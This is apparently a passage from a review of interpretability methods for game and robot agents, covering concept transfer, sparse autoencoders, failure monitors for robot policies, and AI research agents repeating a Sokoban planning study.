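Pravetz concludes that a transfer succeeds when the source policy is strong and the other agent's clusters are usable, but acknowledges that both successful transfers had the same target.

Several details make it doubtful that strategic concepts moved between agents. After matching, the reported similarity was only 0.045 and 0.021 in the two successful pairs, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. Pravetz treats the centres as comparable because every network outputs 128 numbers, but the coin-seeking agent with shuffled activations showed that outputs of the same length can have different meanings. The best transfer also came from an unlikely source, the imitation agent. In its own games, its network put every position into a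 single cluster, and its small policy won 98% of the time with one fixed action, so that policy can have learned little about telling positions apart. Similarity matching also didn't differ significantly from random matching in a statistical test, mainly because the results of random matching varied so widely.

Pravetz also changed the cluster number given to a small policy, and the policy's move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The cluster number is the policy's only input, so this shows only that the policy chooses different moves for different clusters. It doesn't show that the original agent uses these clusters.

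### The same pipeline in Breakout

When Pravetz applied the pipeline to the Atari game Breakout, it failed before the matching step. The full agents earned 15.1 and 9.8 points per life. Small policies that saw only the cluster number earned 0.3 and 0.5, while a random player earned 0.3. Moving a policy from one agent to the other gave 0.4 or 0.6, which is expected because the policies were barely better than random before the move.

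Pravetz's explanation is that the correct move depends on the ball's speed and direction. Clustering groups frames that look almost the same, even when they require opposite moves. Positions in Go fall more naturally into separate types that require different moves. Pravetz therefore limits the method to environments with this property and makes no claim about larger boards or networks of different designs.

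This boundary is plausible, but one failure doesn't establish it. Breakout also differs from the Go experiments in using images and a different network. Clusters formed from several successive frames might have captured the ball's movement, so the failure may have come from the choice of input. The failure itself was easy to recognise because the small policies had to play the game.

### Studying a foraging agent by its behaviour

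*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of network internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. ForageWorld, a survival game based on Craftax, has a broader task and changing inputs. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Each episode takes place in a new arena of 96×96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9×11 around it. Its network has a memory of 512 numbers, which are not arranged like a board.

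In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied these agents much as biologists study animals, by recording where an agent went and what it encountered there. In a new arena, the agent first made widening loops around its starting point, rather like ants and bees in unfamiliar surroundings. Later it mostly walked straight between food patches it had already found.

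To find out how agents choose a patch, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 cases from five agents. The model uses a patch's history to predict whether the agent will return there. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and they tended to avoid those where they had met predators. These effects are real but predict individual choices poorly. The published fit implies that the model gave the correct answer an average probability of about 53% (geometric mean), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

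The researchers also found that a linear decoder could use the 512 numbers inside the network to estimate the agent's position, relative to its starting point, up to 50–100 steps in the past or future. They interpret this as memory and planning. However, the decoder did no better than chance unless the network was also trained to output the agent's position relative to the start.

Decoding a future position isn't strong evidence of planning. These agents often return to the middle of the arena, so knowing where one is now helps to predict where it will be later. The baseline uses only the average distance travelled, and one that used the agent's current position would be a fairer test. The study includes no interventions on the activations, and it leaves open how the network picks its next patch and whether it compares several routes.

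In the 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues showed that one decoder works for the same agent in many different arenas, but all of these had the same size and orientation. They wrote that they couldn't test larger arenas and that adding a wider range of architectures was difficult. In a later post about this work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) state that the approach generalises across arena sizes and "transfers readily to other recurrent architectures", but they give no figures for either claim.

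This approach may still carry over to new environments better than square-by-square probing. Tracking an agent's path doesn't require a particular network layout, and questions such as "how far back does it remember?" make sense in many environments. But the statistical model needs counts of cows and predators, which anyone applying it to a different game would have to replace. The researchers also couldn't record the exact positions of trees, rocks and lakes, which limited what they could learn about the use of landmarks.

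*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) reports a clearer success with ROTE, a method that uses only an agent's observed actions to infer a program that reproduces them. Programs inferred in one environment transferred to new settings better than any of the alternatives tested. Some of the agents were simple hand-written controllers, which should favour a method that infers programs, but ROTE also predicted people's behaviour well.

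A program that predicts an agent's moves may work quite differently from the agent's network. Two different goals can produce the same behaviour in every level an observer watches, as with the CoinRun agent.

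## Letting an algorithm choose the concepts

Researchers who moved from one game to another could often reuse their procedure, but they had to think of new concepts each time. Several groups have tried to automate this step. Some train sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a network's activations without labels. Others have a program pick from a list of candidate concepts, or give the whole study to AI systems. These approaches all reduce the manual work, but each still needs knowledge of the environment at some step.

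### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A layer with 32 activations can represent more than 32 properties if each property has its own direction instead of its own activation. The directions then overlap, and each activation mixes parts of several properties. Researchers call this superposition, and they use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the separate directions.

Its first half, the encoder, turns the vector of activations x into feature activations a₁, …, a_m, none of them negative. There are usually more features than activations. The second half, the decoder, has a direction uᵢ of length 1 for each feature and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum plus a constant b:

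x̂ = b + a₁u₁ + … + a_m u_m

Training adjusts both halves to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active at once.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), with b = 0. It can rebuild x = (3, 3) by setting the first two features to 3 each, for a total of 6, or by setting the third alone to 4.24. Both reconstructions are equally good, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. If the network often produces vectors in this direction, the third feature will respond to whatever those situations have in common. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations.

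The loss doesn't refer to the environment, so the method needs no labels, rules or board layout. But its output is a set of numbered features, often called a dictionary, and researchers still have to work out what each one means. They also choose the layer, the number of features, the strength of the penalty and the episodes to record.

### Hidden rules in a sorting game

In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), an agent sorts nine coloured shapes into four buckets. It isn't told which shape belongs where, and after each move it learns only whether the game accepted the move. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small transformer on a version with two possible rules:

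| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, so one well-chosen move reveals which rule applies. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues illustrate, the agent starts as if rule 2 applied and switches to rule 1 when the game rejects its move.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from which the agent chooses a shape and a bucket. They added a third term to the loss:

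L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_m) + 0.1‖ℓ − ℓ̂‖²

Here ℓ holds the agent's scores for its possible actions, and ℓ̂ is a linear prediction of those scores from the features. The term penalises the autoencoder for losing information that the agent's choice depends on. It uses only the agent's own output, so researchers could add it for any agent that scores its actions.

To interpret the features, Tan and colleagues used eight concepts of their own, one for each shape and each bucket the agent might choose. For each concept, they collected the features with at least 80% precision, meaning the concept was true in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. At least one such feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions where a shape concept was true, and in all decisions where a bucket concept was true.

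The groups of features were much less precise than the single features. When at least one feature in a group was active, the concept was true 72% of the time for shapes and 51% for buckets. Grouping can lower precision when features overlap on correct activations but not on wrong ones. Suppose five features are all active on the same 80 decisions where the concept is true, and each is also active on a different 20 where it is false. Each feature has a precision of 80%, but the group is active on 180 decisions and the concept is true in only 80 of them, or 44%.

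Some individual features are easier to understand. One is active when the agent starts an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. This move works about half the time, as expected for a first guess about the rule.

Coverage for buckets is perfect partly because the bucket is part of the action and the third loss term trains the features to predict actions. Tan and colleagues don't report results without this term, with shuffled labels, or on an untrained network, and they don't intervene on the features. They limit their conclusion to this two-rule game, and it isn't known whether the same features would appear in an agent trained on other rules.

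### Finding features for a robot's movements

Several groups have applied sparse autoencoders to vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. One such model, OpenVLA, has 7 billion weights and outputs each arm movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Another, π0.5, combines a vision-language network with a smaller network, the action expert, which computes several movements at once. Researchers often test these models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with suites of ten tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove.

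In a language model, people can often guess a feature's meaning from the texts in which it is active or the words it makes more likely. A robot's movements don't come with words, and watching videos for every feature takes a long time. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, therefore looked for features that change when something happens in the task. Their method has four steps:

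1. A program approximates the path of the robot's arm by straight segments that stay within a set distance of it. The points where segments meet mark moments at which something probably happened. There are about four to seven per episode.
2. The program groups similar moments within each task, using the camera images, the state of the arm and gripper, and how far the episode has progressed. It keeps groups that occur in at least half of the episodes.
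3. It ranks features by how clearly their activation jumps, drops or peaks at these moments.
4. The researchers switch off one top-ranked feature at a time during new episodes and record how often the robot succeeds.

To switch off feature i, they subtract only its contribution, x′ = x − aᵢuᵢ, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in the network. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the features in each group.

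| Network and layer | No change | Top features by events | Top features by average activation | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language network, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

In OpenVLA, switching off the features tied to events does far more damage than switching off those that are just very active. In π0.5's vision-language network, switching off any single feature has little effect. In its action expert, switching off any of the most active features stops the robot from succeeding, whether or not the feature is tied to events. Ranking features by their ties to events therefore has a clear advantage only in OpenVLA, and Jin and colleagues conclude that a good place to intervene in one architecture doesn't carry over directly to another.

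They also replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. With π0.5, the robot still succeeded more than 95% of the time. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot failed every task. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors make OpenVLA output slightly wrong movements, which add up over an episode. An autoencoder can therefore explain almost all of the variance and still lose information the agent needs.

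Some edits changed how the robot moved without making it fail. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher, and it succeeded in every trial. Jin and colleagues found two features with this effect, but one came from the random sample rather than from a ranking.

This method uses knowledge of the environment to define events. The definition rests on the assumption that important moments change the arm's path, so the program misses the moment when an object slips from the gripper while the arm keeps moving. A chess agent has no arm, so someone would have to define its events differently. A vision-language model writes short labels for the events, but the features remain unnamed, and Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features is still unclear.

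### Letting another model describe the features

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 episodes of OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks and trained a dictionary of 2,048 features, at most 64 of which can be active at a time. They then had a vision-language model describe the features.

They first tested whether the features could predict that an episode would fail. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. The features reached 0.81 and the original activations 0.80. The dictionary therefore preserves the information about failure, and its main advantage over the activations is that people may be able to interpret its features.

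For each feature, the researchers then picked the 30 episodes in which it was most active. For feature 480, 29 of those 30 episodes failed. The researchers gave a vision-language model clips in which the feature's activation rose. In two tasks, the model's output described an arm approaching a moka pot without picking it up. In another task, the same feature was active when the arm held a mug near an open microwave, so a description that fits one task may be wrong for another.

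To check the descriptions, a judge model that saw only a description predicted how active the feature would be in new clips. Its average AUROC was 0.76, against 0.58 when it received the description of a different feature. Results varied between descriptions, and one did worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis and the features as markers of failure rather than causes of it.

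Some features may be associated with failure because they detect a task that OpenVLA usually fails. Three of the five features most associated with failure have all of their top 30 episodes in the task with two moka pots, where OpenVLA succeeds only 12% of the time. A feature that only detected this task would have about 26 failures among its top 30 episodes, while these three each have 29.

### Names from a fixed list

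Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, returned to hand-chosen concepts but used them only after training the autoencoder. Their list contains states, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decisions, such as "the gripper closes next". In simulation, the simulator labels every frame.

A program names a feature after a concept if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. The name has to pass the same test on new episodes. For OpenVLA, these include episodes from a task that the researchers didn't use to train the dictionary or choose the names.

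At new starting positions, 15 to 31 features per suite kept names that describe a decision, and 13 to 28 kept names that describe a state. Some names also remained valid on the unseen task. None of the controls, including individual neurons and a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA, produced any name that remained valid. These controls make the evidence stronger than the GOHR study's.

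Ahmed and colleagues present this as an answer to Swann and colleagues, who had concluded that most features in such models are memorised, or active in only a narrow set of episodes or scenes, and had classed fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features as general. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this resulted from how the earlier study built and named its features. But at most 59 of the 16,384 features in each of their own OpenVLA dictionaries, or about one in 280, kept a name at new starting positions. The two counts measure different things, since a general feature may match nothing on the list. Still, Ahmed and colleagues have shown only that some features keep their meaning in new episodes, and haven't shown that most do.

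They also tested the names by holding one feature at a high value while the robot worked. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm as the name predicted for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions had almost no effect.

In π0.5, the same procedure moved the arm the opposite way. Holding the feature for one horizontal direction high cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature's name was still correct as a prediction, because the policy's next movement usually went that way when the feature was active. Linear probes trained on the same labels also pointed the wrong way. This is a stronger form of the mismatch between detecting and steering that Sadeghi and Becker found in language models. A researcher who tested the method only on OpenVLA could have assumed that a feature's name also predicts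 the effect of amplifying it.

A monitor that read only the named features detected failures about as well as one that read all the activations, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.988 on π0.5 in simulation. Explaining the failures was harder, and for OpenVLA the written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their hand-chosen list of concepts, which lacks the task-phase concepts needed to tell types of failure apart. The autoencoder needed no concepts, but the list still limited what the method could explain.

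### How far the dictionaries carried over

| Study | Separate dictionaries for | Source of the names | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The one agent studied | Eight concepts chosen by the researchers | New decisions in the same game |
| Jin and colleagues | Each network, layer and suite of tasks | None for features, a model's labels for events | Other tasks in the same suite |
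| Rogers and colleagues | The one model studied, all ten tasks together | A model's descriptions | New clips from the same tasks |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Each network and layer, and each suite for OpenVLA | A fixed list with automatic labels | New episodes, and for OpenVLA an unseen task |

None of these studies applied a dictionary learned from one agent to a different agent. A dictionary from one of the two robot models could not be used on the other without some translation, because OpenVLA has 4,096 activations per token at the layer studied, and π0.5's two networks have 2,048 and 1,024.

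Some evidence suggests that features transfer between similar tasks. Jin and colleagues switched off features they had selected for one task and measured success on other tasks in the same suite. Success fell nearly as much on those tasks as on the original one, for both OpenVLA and the action expert. The features may therefore serve movements that many tasks share, or they may be so general that removing them disrupts almost anything the robot does.

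The procedure carried over to each new agent but needed adjusting. For π0.5 on a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues first had to subtract an average vector that made up 88–95% of the length of every activation vector. Without this step, no penalty strength gave a suitable dictionary. They also changed the penalty strength from one network to another but kept the same thresholds for naming a feature.

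### Picking concepts by the decisions they affect

An algorithm can also choose among concepts that someone has already written down. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) does this for agents that answer a set of yes-or-no questions about the situation, then choose an action from the answers alone. The algorithm decides which questions to include. A concept is useful if leaving it out would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions.

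To measure this, the algorithm uses action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Suppose the coin-seeking agent has the coin on a neighbouring square in the same row, either on its left or on its right. If the coin is on the left, moving left is worth 0.99 and moving right is worth 0.97, because the agent then needs two more steps to reach the coin. If the coin is on the right, the values swap, so the distance between the two states is 0.02. The question "Is the coin on the left?" separates the states, whereas "Is the coin red?" doesn't if colour has no effect on reward.

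The algorithm looks for a set of at most k concepts that minimizes the total distance between the pairs of states the concepts fail to separate. This total also counts differences that don't affect the best action. For example, states with the coin one step and three steps to the left are also 0.02 apart, although the agent should move left in both. Raman and colleagues therefore include a setting that requires the chosen concepts to separate a minimum share of the pairs of states in which the agent acts differently.

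Raman and colleagues prove that using the chosen concepts reduces the agent's expected reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest distance between any two states that the concepts fail to separate, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. This guarantee can be very weak. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 400 in a game where the total reward is always below 1. However, they report that the selected concepts matched or outperformed hand-picked sets in several standard environments and in healthcare simulations.

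The algorithm can choose only from concepts proposed by people or a language model. In Othello, it would probably choose MINE and YOURS over BLACK and WHITE if all four were candidates, because a disc's colour is of little use unless you know whose turn it is.

Raman and colleagues designed the method to build new agents, not to interpret existing ones. A researcher could still use it to decide which concepts to probe for first. But the ranking would show which concepts matter for acting well in the environment, and a trained network may succeed in some other way.

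Even a familiar concept can need a new definition in each environment. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, train agents whose rules use relations such as "left of". In the Atari game Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any height, and in Skiing, the relation depends on the midpoint between two flags. GRAIL starts from a language model's generic version of "left of" and adjusts it during training in each game. Nobody has to write the definition by hand, but the system still needs a description of the task and a way to recognise the objects. The definition it learns in one game also isn't right for the next.

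### AI systems that repeat the Sokoban study

Station is a research environment in which several AI agents based on language models choose their own questions, run experiments and read each other's papers. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Station's developers gave six agents the Sokoban environment, a trained Sokoban network and the question of whether model-free agents form internal plans. The six agents used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They had no internet access and didn't receive the paper by Bush and colleagues.

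Two additions to Station were meant to keep the agents from drifting towards easy questions. A supervising agent made the others stay on a research topic for at least 60 rounds, and every 50 rounds each agent had to review its own work as an outside expert would. After 300 rounds, another AI agent wrote a report of about 8,000 words, and a language model checked the report against 11 findings from the original study. The table shows the average percentage of those findings recovered over three runs, along with results for two other research systems given the same materials.

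| System | What probes can read (4 findings) | How plans develop (4) | Interventions (3) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 99.1 | 63.9 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 52.8 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 41.7 | 8.3 | 0 | 18.2 |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |

The developers examined the other systems' records and found that poor early choices of what to probe for had hindered all the later work. Choosing good concepts mattered as much for the AI systems as it had for people. Station's agents usually found concepts similar to the original ones, but they missed that the network searches forward from boxes and backward from targets. When the developers removed the supervisor and the regular reviews, Station's score fell to 57.9%, mostly because the agents kept probing instead of moving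 on to interventions.

The agents may have remembered these findings rather than discovered them. The developers acknowledge that they can't rule out that the language models had seen the paper during training, since it appeared in April 2025 and the models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026. But they point out that the other systems recovered little despite using models from the same companies, that asking a model directly also recovered little, and that a finding counted only if the report gave experimental evidence for it.

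These arguments make it unlikely that memory alone explains the result. But even a vague memory that direction probes work in Sokoban would help with the step where the other systems failed. The direction concepts were public before April 2025, since Taufeeque and colleagues used them in their 2024 paper, so all of the models could have learned about them in training. An agent from an unpublished environment would be a better test.

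The test has other limits. Stephen Chung, one of Station's two developers, also co-wrote the original Sokoban study. However, the developers fixed the list of findings before the runs and published all the reports, so others can check the scoring. In a blind check, one of the original study's authors agreed with the automatic grading in 64 of 66 judgements. Some of the 11 findings also describe the original study's method, such as its use of a probe that reads only a small area of the board, so a system that found the same plans in a different way would lose points.

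On two other recent studies, Station recovered 70.4% and 41.9% of the findings. The lower score came from a study of how recurrent networks remember past inputs. The agents had to train their own networks for this study, and they often worked on improving the networks' memory instead of explaining it. Giving the Sokoban agents a trained network and a clear question may therefore have made their task easier.

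### If repeating a study becomes cheap

Station runs on Sokoban each took 34 to 57 hours of experiment time. A third of the way through, the agents had recovered 72.4% of the findings on average. If a similar system worked on unfamiliar agents, refitting probes or training a new dictionary would no longer be a serious obstacle, because someone who wanted to understand a particular agent could have the system study it.

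If findings didn't transfer, unexamined agents would still be hard to predict, and checking explanations would take more work. Researchers can verify a finding thoroughly once if it holds for a whole class of agents, then run a quick test on each new agent. But they would have to verify a separate explanation for every agent if each one needed its own.

Station's score doesn't show how reliable a new explanation would be. It measures how many known findings appear in a report, and a false claim elsewhere in the report doesn't lower it. For a new agent, there would be no such list of findings. The instructions for the final report also allow negative results to be left out, so a reader might not learn how many concepts the agents tried before one worked. The search for a concept in Mini PacMan had the same problem. Station's full records are public, though, so someone could count the attempts.

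Agreement with human researchers doesn't prove a finding either. In another project, Station's agents studied how one language model picks up another's preferences from unrelated data, such as number sequences. They found that the effect was strongest when the add-on trained for this purpose was medium-sized. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern, but later work showed that the pattern disappears with enough data and a learning rate suited to each add-on size.

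Programs can run some checks without knowing the right answer, such as Ahmed and colleagues' tests on new episodes, untrained networks and interventions. The reversed movements in π0.5 show why a correct name isn't enough. Judging which questions are worth asking is harder to automate. One of the original study's authors rated 24 of the Station agents' research proposals that went beyond the paper, and gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5. The author objected that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about whether and how the agent plans.
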